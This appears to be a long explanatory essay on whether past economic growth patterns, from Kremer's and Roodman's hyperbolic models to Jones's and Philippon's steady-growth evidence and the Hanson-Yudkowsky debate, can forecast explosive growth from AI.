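India and China had enormous populations for most of history but did not become the richest countries. Kremer argues that this is consistent with his theory because countries can use one another's inventions, so the relevant population is everyone whose ideas can eventually spread to a place. Belgium is richer than the much more populous Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) because it has the skills and institutions to use technology from everywhere. Extra people might also make everyone poorer, which would give each person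 less opportunity to invent. Kremer calculates that this would reduce the total number of inventions only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income.

The assumption about ideas is more doubtful, because it implies that a given number of people can always improve technology by the same percentage. Suppose instead that each invention adds a fixed amount to A. That amount is a smaller and smaller percentage as technology improves, so

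growth of A = g × L / A

At subsistence, A is proportional to L^(1−β). Substituting this makes population growth proportional to L^β, so B falls from 1 to about two thirds. Growth still accelerates, but less sharply. The feedback can therefore continue even if new ideas become harder to find, as long as population grows fast enough to compensate. It ends if extra output stops producing extra people.

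### How a hyperbola reaches infinity

The rule given earlier for the time left before output becomes infinite comes from solving the hyperbolic formula. Written as an equation for the yearly increase in output, it is

dY/dt = s × Y^(1+B)

The trick is to follow Y^(−B), which shrinks as Y grows. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

−B × Y^(−B−1) × s × Y^(1+B) = −B × s

This is a constant, so Y^(−B) falls in a straight line. If it starts at Y₀^(−B), it reaches zero after Y₀^(−B) / (B × s) years, and output is then infinite. The current growth rate is s × Y₀^B, so

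time left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

Output after t years is Y₀ × (1 − t / time left)^(−1/B).

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind his study for Open Philanthropy, has a preferred estimate of 0.55 for B. An economy growing by 3% a year would then become infinite in 1 / (0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. Most of the acceleration comes near the end (author's arithmetic):

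| Years from now | Growth per year | Output compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 |
| 30 | 5.9% | 3.5 times |
| 45 | 12% | 12 times |
| 54.5 | 30% | 66 times |
| 60.6 | infinite | infinite |

In the forecast, growth becomes explosive, by the usual threshold, six years before the formula breaks down. Only this part of the forecast could come true, and it requires the formula to hold while output rises 66-fold. The formula has already failed to predict the steady growth of recent decades.

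Sixty-one years from 2026 is 2087, forty years after Roodman's median date of 2047. The dates differ because he fits his model to the whole record since 10,000 BC, and growth since 1990 has been slower than that record would suggest. For a simple hyperbola with his B to reach infinity in 2047, the economy would have had to grow by about 6.5% a year in 2019 (author's arithmetic, ignoring random shocks), roughly twice as fast as it did.

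The exponent and the date are also hard to estimate separately, so a curve can fit the past well and still leave the date uncertain by decades. In an earlier study described by Yakovenko, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted the population record with doomsday fixed at 2030, 2040 or 2050, and got values for k of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. Yakovenko considers all three values compatible with a simple hyperbola, given the accuracy of the data.

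### A test on isolated regions

Even a perfect fit would not prove that population drove the acceleration. Kremer shows that the same record could arise if technology's growth rate depended only on the level of technology, rising as the cube of that level. He rejects this explanation for modern times because he thinks technology doubled after the Second World War, which would have made technological growth eight times faster. But he grants that it might have held until recently, so he looked for evidence that did not depend on the history of the world as a whole.

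Exponential growth does not require people to influence one another. If two populations each grow by 1% a year, their total grows by 1% a year, whether or not they meet. In Kremer's model, contact matters because people benefit from every inventor whose ideas can reach them, so if a sea divides the world, the larger part should advance faster.

Something like this happened at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, when melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several regions. Kremer assumes that population was at first proportional to land, so larger regions began with more people. He then compares the regions around 1500, just after Columbus restored contact between the Old World and the Americas. The last column has his model's predictions:

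| Region | Land, million km² | Population, millions | People per km² | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38.43 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.69 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | 0 | – |

The ranking by technology was the same as the ranking by land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, with their farms, cities and elaborate calendars. The people of mainland Australia were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers and methods of making fire, and they had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. (Kremer gives its area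 as 680 km² in his text and ten times that in his table, but it is the smallest region either way.)

If land area made no difference, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, because four things can be arranged in 24 ways. Including Flinders Island lowers the chance to one in 120. The pattern of densities also looks somewhat hyperbolic. Australia has over a hundred times as much land as Tasmania but a similar density, while the Old World has eleven times as much land as Australia and more than 150 times its density. In the model, extra land makes little difference while populations are small but a large difference once growth takes off.

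The exact numbers fit less well. The Americas had over six times the predicted density. Kremer can raise the prediction to about 0.2 people per km² by assuming a larger population in 10,000 BC and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region. He also acknowledges that the test requires population to have a much stronger effect on growth than his estimates from world population suggest. With the effect he uses, the Old World's population should have been growing by about 1.4% a year in 1500 and become infinite around 1573 (author's arithmetic). His own table shows the world's population growing by about 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century.

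The main weakness is that there are only five cases, and their land areas were not randomly assigned. A larger continent has more inventors, but also more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and more varied climates. Those other advantages could produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors did not matter. The odds of 1 in 24 and 1 in 120 are evidence only against pure chance, and they treat the regions as otherwise comparable. Flinders Island adds little support, since a tiny group can die out from bad luck even if there is no general law of innovation.

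Kremer also mentions Britain and Japan. Britain fell behind the rest of Europe after the sea separated them around 5500 BC, and immigrants later brought farming and metalworking. Japan's early history seems similar. Both cases support the idea that isolation slows progress, but they do not show how strongly growth depends on population. The test as a whole makes the feedback more plausible without showing that it was strong or steady enough to produce a single curve.

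### What supporters infer today

Roodman plots world output against the number of years before 2047, with both on logarithmic scales, so that a hyperbola becomes a straight line. Farming and industry then look like "gentle ripples" on a long climb. But almost any departure from the trend looks small on such a graph. His series rises more than 45,000-fold, so a point where output was 50% above trend would be higher than the line by only about 4% of the graph's height (author's arithmetic). His own statistical tests also show that growth was surprisingly fast in the nineteenth century and has been surprisingly slow since 1990. The long-run trend may be real, but these deviations are large enough to matter to people living through them.

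Roodman reads the predicted infinity as a possible sign that output "may yet greatly increase", most plausibly because of AI. He thinks it could also mean that growth could destroy something the economy depends on, such as its natural resources, and cause a collapse. Both readings fit his broader conclusion that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest. He also points out that growth can accelerate without limit and never produce infinite output at a finite date, as in Lee's model, from which Kremer's descends.

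Roodman also thinks acceleration is easier to explain than steady growth. In standard economic models, output can be reinvested in machines, people and new ideas. If all three respond to output, growth almost never settles at a constant positive rate unless the modeller assumes one. He therefore thinks the past two centuries of steady growth in income per person need explaining at least as much as the earlier acceleration. This is a good argument against treating steady growth as the natural state of an economy. It is weaker evidence that acceleration will return, because steady growth may have causes that the models leave out.

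Other supporters rely on the curve to different degrees. Davidson's suggestion that AI could restart the feedback depends on the mechanism being real, but not on the data closely fitting a hyperbola. Karnofsky, in Cold Takes, calls the record a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth. If better data ruled out that acceleration, he would find the overall case for explosive growth somewhat weaker, but would still consider such growth possible because most mainstream growth models predict it under full automation. The AI researcher Paul Christiano influenced the debate partly through conversation, and the blogger Scott Alexander's essay about von Foerster on the SSC Podcast (2019) credits him with most of its good ideas. Roodman lists Andrey Korotayev among several researchers who have fitted hyperbolas to population or output, and notes that their papers typically report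 no standard errors, which would show how uncertain the fitted curves are.

The continuous view also implies much more warning than Hanson's. On a hyperbola with a B of 0.55, growth takes about 30 years to rise from 5% to 30% a year (author's arithmetic). In Hanson's scenario, output is already doubling within a year three years after growth first leaves its trend. A sudden jump would therefore be evidence against a continuation of the historical curve, even if AI eventually made the economy just as large.

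## The view that the past accelerations form no usable class

Hanson and Roodman disagree about the shape of economic history, but both use it to forecast. Two critics doubt that it can support a forecast. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the early record is too poor to show a trend and that the Industrial Revolution may have been a separate event. Yudkowsky would object even if the record were perfect, because he thinks that AI that improves itself would be a new kind of cause and that growth rates produced by other causes provide little evidence about it.

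### Garfinkel on the historical record

Ben Garfinkel disputes the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. That claim is Kremer's version of the continuous view, with a scale exponent of about 1.

Everyone agrees that growth rose sharply around the Industrial Revolution, so the rise does not show which explanation of it is right. Kremer's theory implies that growth had already been rising for thousands of years. If industry instead removed some barrier, earlier growth could have been flat or erratic. Garfinkel therefore thinks that only evidence from before industry, or perhaps only from before 1500, can distinguish the two theories.

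Garfinkel considers most of the data for that period extremely unreliable. As far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Modest errors in such figures can reverse the conclusion that growth accelerated. Suppose there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 420 million in 1500. Population rose 42-fold up to the year 1, but would have risen about 400-fold at the growth rate of the later period, so growth seems to have accelerated. If there were really 255 million people in the year 1, 50% more, population would have risen 64-fold up to that year, compared with 28-fold at the later rate, so growth would have slowed down (author's arithmetic). Christiano, who defends continuous acceleration in the comments on Garfinkel's post, accepts that the error could easily be this large.

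Archaeologists have newer population estimates, which they make by dating charcoal and human remains and treating the number of finds from each period as a rough measure of population. In many regions these estimates rise quickly, which researchers often attribute to intensive farming, and then level off or fall. Garfinkel counts this as weak evidence against a steady climb, although he sees about a one in three chance that the dates are useless for this purpose. In his simplest regression on the older population figures, B is not clearly above zero until about 1750, but he and Roodman disagree about the statistics.

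Garfinkel's alternative is a phase transition, a fairly brief change from slow to fast economic growth. As far as he knows, most prominent economic historians favour some version of this. It would also help to explain why industry began in Britain even though China had perhaps thirty times as many people. Among modern countries, barriers to growth can matter more than population. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, though the two countries have a lot in common. Garfinkel suggests that similar barriers, such as the need to get nearly all energy from plants and animals, once held back every country. Economists have also built models in which growth jumps when industry overtakes farming, so the idea is at least coherent.

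Christiano replies that this story also rests on weak evidence, because the belief in sudden revolutions comes largely from the same patchy history that Garfinkel distrusts. Christiano thinks that if we discard all of that history, we should prefer continuous acceleration because it needs fewer assumptions. Garfinkel also lists seven ways industrial economies differ from farming ones, including their energy sources, education and financial institutions. Christiano argues that if these changed independently, growth should have risen gradually. Garfinkel answers that historians link the changes in a kind of chain reaction, but admits their accounts are never very satisfying.

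Christiano's objection is strong against anyone who is confident that there were two sudden jumps. It is much weaker against Garfinkel's main conclusion that we know little about growth before industrialization. Garfinkel claims only that a phase transition is at least about as plausible as a noisy hyperbola.

### What Garfinkel leaves open about AI

Garfinkel hardly discusses AI. He denies that a long-standing trend already gives us strong reason to expect explosive growth. He leaves open whether AI could cause it, and whether growth could jump again for some other reason.

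In reply to Roodman, Garfinkel even says that someone fully convinced of the episodic view should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, shows how such a number can arise. It estimates the chance of another success as

(successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

Foraging and farming each gave way to a faster mode of growth. With two successes in two cases, the rule of succession puts the chance that the current mode will do the same at three quarters (author's arithmetic). But the rule assumes that the cases resemble one another, which Garfinkel has reason to doubt, and it doesn't predict when the change would come or whether AI would cause it. One commenter on his post suggests that the Industrial Revolution was the steep part of a single S-shaped curve, in which case growth would fall towards zero as the world runs out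 of transformative inventions. That future is also compatible with the Industrial Revolution having been a one-off event.

The two sides are closer in practice than their arguments about data suggest. Christiano sums up his conclusion from historical extrapolation as "maybe, maybe not". He still considers this an important change from assuming the future will resemble the recent past, and he bases any more definite conclusion on the technology itself.

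In Cold Takes, Karnofsky replies to Garfinkel that if better data ruled out continuous acceleration, he would replace Roodman's extrapolation with Hanson's growth modes and expect a similar result. He quotes Hanson's example of an unusually slow new mode, which doubles output every two years and ends after twenty doublings. Output would grow about a million-fold in those forty years. With Hanson's modes, the economy might reach its physical limits somewhat later than on Roodman's curve, perhaps early in the twenty-second century.

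Karnofsky also wants to rebut the argument that, because growth has long been constant, anyone who predicts transformative AI this century faces a very high burden of proof. To do this, he only needs to show that growth has changed in the past, whether gradually or suddenly.

The rebuttal holds up well against Garfinkel's criticism, since nobody disputes that growth rose enormously with industry, and one such case is enough to show that a long period of steady growth can end. Hanson's replacement forecast is less secure, because his method assumes a fairly regular growth rate within each era. The alternative Garfinkel finds most likely is that growth in each era varied irregularly below some rough ceiling. If so, there may be no regular series of growth modes to extrapolate.

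### Yudkowsky on new kinds of causes

Yudkowsky's objection comes from a debate with Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very rapidly. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. By Hanson's account, they disagreed most about whether a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

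Yudkowsky accepts that outside views sometimes work better than inside ones. The distinction comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky describes a study of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they also said one day before, so their own history would have given them the right answer. He argues that the outside view works here because the new essay is as similar to the old ones as they are to one another, and much the same habits produce them all.

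Some new things are also predictable without any record of similar cases. Engineers could calculate the path of the first moon rocket before launch because they understood each part precisely. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI differs from both the essays and the rocket, because there are no earlier cases with the same causes and nobody can calculate its behaviour in detail. He recommends what he calls the "weak inside view", which means thinking through the causes and accepting only rough conclusions that the arguments heavily favour.

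Yudkowsky's main example is Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every 18 months, which is a hundredfold improvement in ten years. If minds running a million times faster than human brains took over chip design, they would do ten million years of thinking in those ten years. Extending the old curve implies that all this thinking would produce only the hundredfold improvement that human engineers would have achieved anyway. Yudkowsky finds this absurd, because human thought was one of the main causes of the trend. He predicts that progress would speed up, but declines to say by how much.

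A reader named Russell replied to *The Weak Inside View*, the post in which Yudkowsky made this argument, that computers already do much of the work of designing chips. He said that each generation of chips needs more help from machines just to keep up the old pace, because the remaining problems are harder. Yudkowsky's conclusion may still be right for a million-fold increase in speed, but the reply shows how reasoning from one cause can overlook another that has the opposite effect.

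Yudkowsky asks the same questions about growth modes: why the earlier jumps happened, why they were similar in size, and whether the same causes still operate. Without answers, he sees little reason to expect the series to continue. He uses the origin of life to show how badly a trend can fail, since no extrapolation from stars and planets would have predicted life. By his account, the universe contained nothing that copied itself for about nine billion years. Then a molecule began copying itself, some of its copies were better at copying, and this eventually led to animals.

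Yudkowsky admits that he probably would not have predicted squirrels either, even if he had watched the first molecule copy itself. The example supports his claim that new causes can break old trends, but it also counts against his method, which relies on people being able to work out the consequences in advance.

### Hanson's defence of extrapolation

Hanson denies that he relies on surface resemblances while Yudkowsky reasons about causes. He argues that every forecast ignores most details and keeps a few, and that the right ones to keep depend on the purpose. We need a hammer's volume and weight to work out how hard it is to carry around, and its colour and texture to judge it as a wall decoration, but neither description is deeper than the other.

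For machine intelligence, Hanson prefers concepts from the study of economic growth, which thousands of researchers have tested over decades on many kinds of innovation. In his published debate with Yudkowsky, he objects that Yudkowsky developed his concepts of intelligence and "optimization" largely alone, and that few other people have tried them. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* quotes an earlier warning from Hanson that people always find reasons why the current case is exceptional, as they did during the dotcom boom.

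This is a strong reason to distrust an elaborate new theory, but Hanson does not show that such theories have done worse than simple extrapolation when the underlying causes changed, which is the case in dispute. Yudkowsky asked for examples of such a case and could not think of one. Russell offered Ted Nelson's Xanadu project and a company called Star Bridge, whose plans failed because they bet on computers improving faster or slower than Moore's law. But human engineers were designing the chips throughout, so these failures are weak evidence about what happens when something else takes over that work.

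Hanson's position is also milder than Yudkowsky sometimes makes it sound. On Overcoming Bias, he says that outside views deserve as much attention as inside ones but do not trump them. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes did not continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. In *Foom Debate, Again*, on the same blog, he calls the past jumps a "useful if weak" starting point, which seems about right given that there are only three or four of them.

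### The speed of AI in different classes

Yudkowsky calls the dispute over what AI resembles "reference class tennis", because each player can return the other's class with a new one. The table shows what some of these classes imply for a world economy that now doubles every 22 years:

| AI resembles | What happened before | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and computers | Growth stayed about the same | about 22 years |
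| Farming and industry | Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and about 41 times faster with industry | 5 to 28 weeks |
| Human brains, measured by the growth of early human populations | Doubling time fell from 34 million to 230,000 years | about 8 weeks |
| Human brains, measured by today's economy | Doubling time fell from 34 million to 22 years | about 7 minutes |

The author calculated the figures in the last column. The farming and industry figures follow Hanson's method but use today's doubling time of 22 years for industry. Both rows on brains start from Hanson's figure for the growth of animal brains.

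The electricity row is consistent with electricity having been important. The economic historian Anton Howes, commenting on Garfinkel's post, explains that each invention gives the economy a limited boost. The first farms to replace ploughs with tractors gain a great deal, later ones gain less, and the boost ends when every farm has a tractor. Steady growth is a series of many such boosts. If AI belongs in this class, it could transform many industries while only keeping growth at its usual rate.

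The two rows on brains describe the same event but differ by a factor of about 10,000. The higher speed comes from comparing natural selection with everything people have achieved since, and the lower one from comparing it with only the spread of early humans. Nobody in the debate forecasts an economy that doubles in seven minutes. Yudkowsky draws only the qualitative lesson from this class that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will be far too cautious.

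The choice of class also affects who is expected to benefit. Hanson notes that the first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, whereas farming and industry spread their gains more widely because other people could copy them. He therefore expects many groups to share in the gains from AI. Yudkowsky compares AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence, and expects one system to pull far ahead. A writer using the name taw put predictions of an AI "singularity" in a class with all past beliefs in a coming new world, and claimed that none of these had come true. That class implies a zero chance of a singularity, so the question of its speed doesn't arise.

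A forecaster can assign probabilities to several classes instead of choosing one. Someone who is 90% sure that AI resembles electricity, and otherwise thinks it resembles farming and industry, should expect ordinary growth but allow a 10% chance of explosive growth. Roodman makes a similar point in his reply to Garfinkel, where he says that adding even a little of his own model to a conventional forecast noticeably raises the odds of extreme outcomes. But a forecaster cannot derive the 90% from two cases of accelerating growth, so it has to rest on judgements about AI itself.

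## The view that steady modern growth is the better guide

Economists who expect AI to resemble electricity can argue that the last 150 years deserve more weight than the last 10,000. National accounts are imperfect measurements of output, but the figures for the Bronze Age are largely guesswork. AI will also arrive in an economy much more like that of 1950 than 1500. The richest countries now employ millions of researchers, and people there no longer have more children as their incomes rise. If the causes of growth have changed, the older record is weaker evidence about how AI will affect growth.

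### Two per cent a year since 1870

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) includes the graph that best supports this view. It shows US income per person since 1870 staying mostly close to a line that rises by 2% a year. Starting earlier lowers the average, to about 1.7% a year in Maddison's estimates for 1820 to 2008 (author's arithmetic). Over 150 years, growth at 2% multiplies income by about 20, while growth at 1.7% multiplies it by about 12.

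Electricity, cars, computers and the internet all spread in that time, but none moved growth far from 2% for long. If each invention gives only a limited boost, as Howes argues, it may have taken all of them to keep growth at its usual rate.

Growth looks less steady over shorter periods. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reports that US output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and by only 1.6% a year since. That slowdown makes a large difference to living standards, but it is tiny compared with the gap between 2% and 30% growth.

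### More researchers for the same growth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, sets out his influential explanation for the steady rate in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2024). Like Kremer, he starts from the fact that everyone can use the same idea. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, which depends on how many people look for them.

Ideas may also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A simple formula includes both effects:

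growth of A = R / A^β

Here A is the stock of ideas, R is the number of researchers (in suitable units), and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If R is fixed, growth slows as A rises. Growth stays constant only if R grows β times as fast as A.

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much harder research has become. Keeping up Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while the growth each researcher produces has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. They estimate that β is about 3 for the whole economy, so each time technology doubles, it takes eight times as many researchers to keep growth at the same rate.

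Jones's growth accounting divides US growth since the 1950s into its sources:

| Source of growth in income per person | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of people's talents and other resources | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| Population growth, which adds researchers | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

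Only the last source could continue indefinitely, and Jones attributes at most about a fifth of growth to it. Years of schooling cannot rise forever, and no more than 100% of people can work or do research. If the other sources ran out, growth would fall to about 0.3% a year, or to zero if population also stopped growing. On this account, growth stayed near 2% because several temporary changes happened to offset one another.

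The slowdown could still be a long way off, because only about one American worker in a hundred does research and that share could double several more times. How much growth is attributed to each source also depends on the model. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary paper by Jones and Tonetti (2026), instead divides work into tasks and finds that better machines account for most productivity growth. Within tasks, machines' productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, so the economy gains whenever a task passes from people to machines. If so, automation has driven growth for decades without speeding it up.

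### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

A second group of economists doubts that productivity ever grew at a steady percentage rate. They study total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that TFP rises by roughly the same amount each year. If US productivity in 1947 counts as 1, it has gained about 0.025 every year since. The percentage rate falls because the same amount is a smaller share of a larger total (author's arithmetic, with 2100 as an extrapolation):

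| Year | Additive growth: level | Additive growth: rate | Level if growth had stayed at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.0 | 2.5% | 1.0 |
| 1987 | 2.0 | 1.25% | 2.7 |
| 2007 | 2.5 | 1.0% | 4.4 |
| 2100 | 4.8 | 0.5% | 44 |

If so, we should have expected the slowdown in productivity growth that has puzzled economists since the 1970s. Growth in income per person has slowed less than growth in total factor productivity, partly because workers have gained more equipment.

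Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive*, test the claim with US data since 1890. (This Jones is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board.) They start by giving exponential growth a probability of 90%. Each model then forecasts productivity ten years ahead, year after year, and scores points according to how likely it had considered the actual result. The difference in total scores changes the odds:

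odds in favour of additive growth = (1/9) × e^(0.25 × difference in scores)

The factor of 0.25 is a precaution against noisy data, which can easily produce a difference of 3. A difference that large only doubles the odds with the factor included, instead of multiplying them by 20. The probability of additive growth stays near 10% until about the 1970s and is close to 100% by 2022. The typical error of a ten-year forecast is about a third smaller with the additive model.

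Jones and colleagues find the same in 22 of 23 countries with data since 1950. (They name Ireland as the exception in their text, but their table shows Greece.) Productivity in Taiwan and South Korea also rose in nearly straight lines during their "miracle" years, but the evidence for China is ambiguous. The additive model also predicted US productivity better than the Survey of Professional Forecasters did, especially between 2010 and 2020.

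The additive model's better fit to the postwar US data is unlikely to be luck. When Philippon simulated economies with exponential growth, the additive model fit better by as large a margin in only about 2% of simulations, or 4% of those with a slowdown. But Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a curve between additive and exponential growth. They also don't explain why the same yearly gain now takes so many more researchers, though they cite Guzey and colleagues (2021), who question whether TFP is the right measure of innovation.

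The size of the yearly gains has sometimes jumped. Philippon finds that British income per person began to rise by larger yearly amounts around 1650 and again around 1830, and that US productivity did so around 1930, after electricity had spread through industry. Jones and colleagues estimate that the US break raised the yearly gain about 3.5-fold.

History then looks like a series of straight lines with bends between them, much as in Hanson's account, but with far smaller jumps. A break as large as the one in 1930 would raise US productivity growth from about 1% to about 3.5% a year (author's arithmetic). Americans would notice that within a decade, but it would be far from explosive growth. The model also can't predict breaks. Neither its additive nor its exponential version predicted the one in the 1930s, so good forecasts between breaks are weak evidence about whether AI will cause another.

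### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

If AI were about to end the period of steady growth, economic statistics might show early signs. William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate at Yale, looked for them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity* (2017). He treats growth above 20% a year as the start of a "singularity" and asks how computers could cause it.

His answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how readily businesses replace workers with machines when machines get cheaper. In his model,

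growth of output = α × (growth of capital + growth of its productivity) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

where α is capital's share of income. If the elasticity is exactly 1, α stays the same and growth is steady. If it is below 1, α shrinks towards zero, and so does growth per person. If it is above 1, α rises towards 1. Machines then produce nearly everything, including more machines, and because the machines also keep improving, growth speeds up without limit.

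In Nordhaus's example, the elasticity is 1.25, machines improve by 10% a year and the workforce stays the same size. Growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages also soar, even though workers' share of income falls almost to zero.

The model suggests six signs of an approaching singularity. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, last updated on 1 July 2026, follows three of them with newer US data and leaves out the others:

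| Sign | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Ambiguous | Left out as hard to measure |
| Faster productivity growth | Negative | Neutral |
| Rising share of income for capital | Positive, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Negative | Left out, since it could go either way |
| Information technology a rising share of capital | Positive, but more than a century away | Mild or strong evidence |
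| Rising productivity that statistics miss | Negative | Left out as hard to measure |

The "century" is a rough extrapolation. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives 80% of income. Its actual share was about 40% and rising by about half a percentage point a year, so it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. But a straight line is a poor way to date a process that accelerates in the model. His data also end between 2012 and 2015, long before chatbots and coding agents. The journal version, Nordhaus (2021), calls the conclusion tentative and presents the tests as early warnings.

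Hanson accepts that the data contradict this model. In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, he adds that it is "far from the only possible" model of a singularity and asks for a simple model that fits better. His own growth modes would be hard to detect with these tests, because a new mode barely affects national statistics until shortly before it takes over.

The Stanford update adds other indicators, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of twelve. Two show strong evidence of a transformation, four show mild evidence and six are neutral. If nothing had changed, two or three of the twelve would show mild or strong evidence by chance (author's arithmetic). Six do, but the method compares each indicator with its level in 2010, so a trend that simply continued after 2010 counts as evidence. Capital's share of income, one of the two strong indicators, has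 continued its earlier trend.

Output and productivity growth, the most direct measures, so far fit the steady view, though they would probably look the same in the early years of an acceleration. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Its director, Erik Brynjolfsson, is more optimistic. Fortune (2026) quoted him in February describing a "productivity revival" and a small group of companies that use AI agents to finish weeks of work in hours. But The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimates that US productivity grew by about 1.9% in 2025, slightly below its long-run average. A few companies can change dramatically without much effect on total productivity.

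### The farmer in 1700

A farmer in 1700 could have made the same argument. His parents and grandparents had lived much as he did, and improvements in ploughs, ships and printing had never doubled the economy within a lifetime, so he would have expected growth to stay that slow. By Philippon's dates, he would have been roughly right until about 1830 and badly wrong after that.

The example of the farmer shows that a long period of stability can end. But people could have used the same example to predict an explosion of growth from electricity in 1900, computers in 1950 and the internet in 1995, and all three predictions would have been wrong.

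A rough calculation takes both points into account. Suppose that today is equally likely to fall anywhere within the period of steady growth that began in 1870. The chance that this period ends by 2100 is then

74 / (156 + 74), or about 32%

because it has lasted 156 years and 2100 is 74 years away. Philippon's three breaks in about 525 years give nearly the same answer. If breaks come at random at that rate, the chance of at least one by 2100 is about 34% (both author's arithmetic). The steady period could also end in a slowdown, and none of the three breaks led to anything like 30% growth. The modern record therefore makes explosive growth this century look unlikely without making it look absurd.

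Roodman's point that modellers usually have to assume steady growth is also a reply to this view, and Nordhaus himself writes that the main models do assume it. Horii's *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (2023) argues that constant exponential growth usually requires a "knife-edge" condition that evidence from individual products and firms does not support. In the formula above, a fixed number of researchers produces constant growth only if β is exactly zero. Growth fades if β is slightly higher and explodes if it is slightly lower.

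The steady 2% growth rate can still be useful for forecasting without an explanation, just as people predicted the tides from old records long before Newton explained them. But unless forecasters know why the rate has been steady, they can't tell which changes would end it. On Davidson's theory, the demographic transition made growth steady by breaking the feedback loop between output and population.

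If that theory is right, steady growth depends on people remaining essential to production. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which machines can do essentially all work, and finds that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones, whose work offers one of the best explanations of the steady rate, considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed growth up, though he expects the tasks that machines do badly to slow the change.

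## How the long-run population and output series were built

The steady 2% rate comes from censuses and national accounts, and few countries had either before the nineteenth century. For the earlier 10,000 years that Hanson and Roodman use, the world output figures come from a few scholars who estimated population, estimated or assumed output per person, and multiplied the two.

### Population estimates that copy one another

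The oldest figures still in use come from the ecologist Edward Deevey, who published them in Scientific American in 1960. He put the human population at 125,000 in one million BC, 1 million in 300,000 BC and 3.34 million in 25,000 BC. According to Roodman, the figure for 300,000 BC comes from multiplying an inhabited area of 85 million km² by a density of 0.012 people per km².

For population figures from 10,000 BC onwards, most writers in the debate rely directly or indirectly on the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane, 2021) points out that McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. Kremer combined the atlas's figures with Deevey's figures for earlier periods, and DeLong took the population series in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.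 – Present* (1998) from Kremer. In *The World Economy*, Maddison used individual studies of the major countries after 1500 but relied heavily on the atlas for earlier dates. By Guinnane's count, Maddison changed 23% of the atlas's figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500.

The French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben dismissed the atlas's data and published his own estimates in 1979. HYDE, a database that climate modellers use, cites the atlas, Maddison and a book by Massimo Livi-Bacci. Roodman thinks the book copies Biraben, and he finds no sign that HYDE adds new evidence about the distant past. HYDE mostly fills in the places and dates between existing estimates.

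| Series | First date | Source of its early population figures |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer | 1 million BC | Deevey, then the atlas |
| DeLong | 1 million BC | Kremer |
| Hanson | 2 million BC | Two newer prehistoric estimates, then DeLong |
| Maddison | AD 1 | Mostly the atlas |
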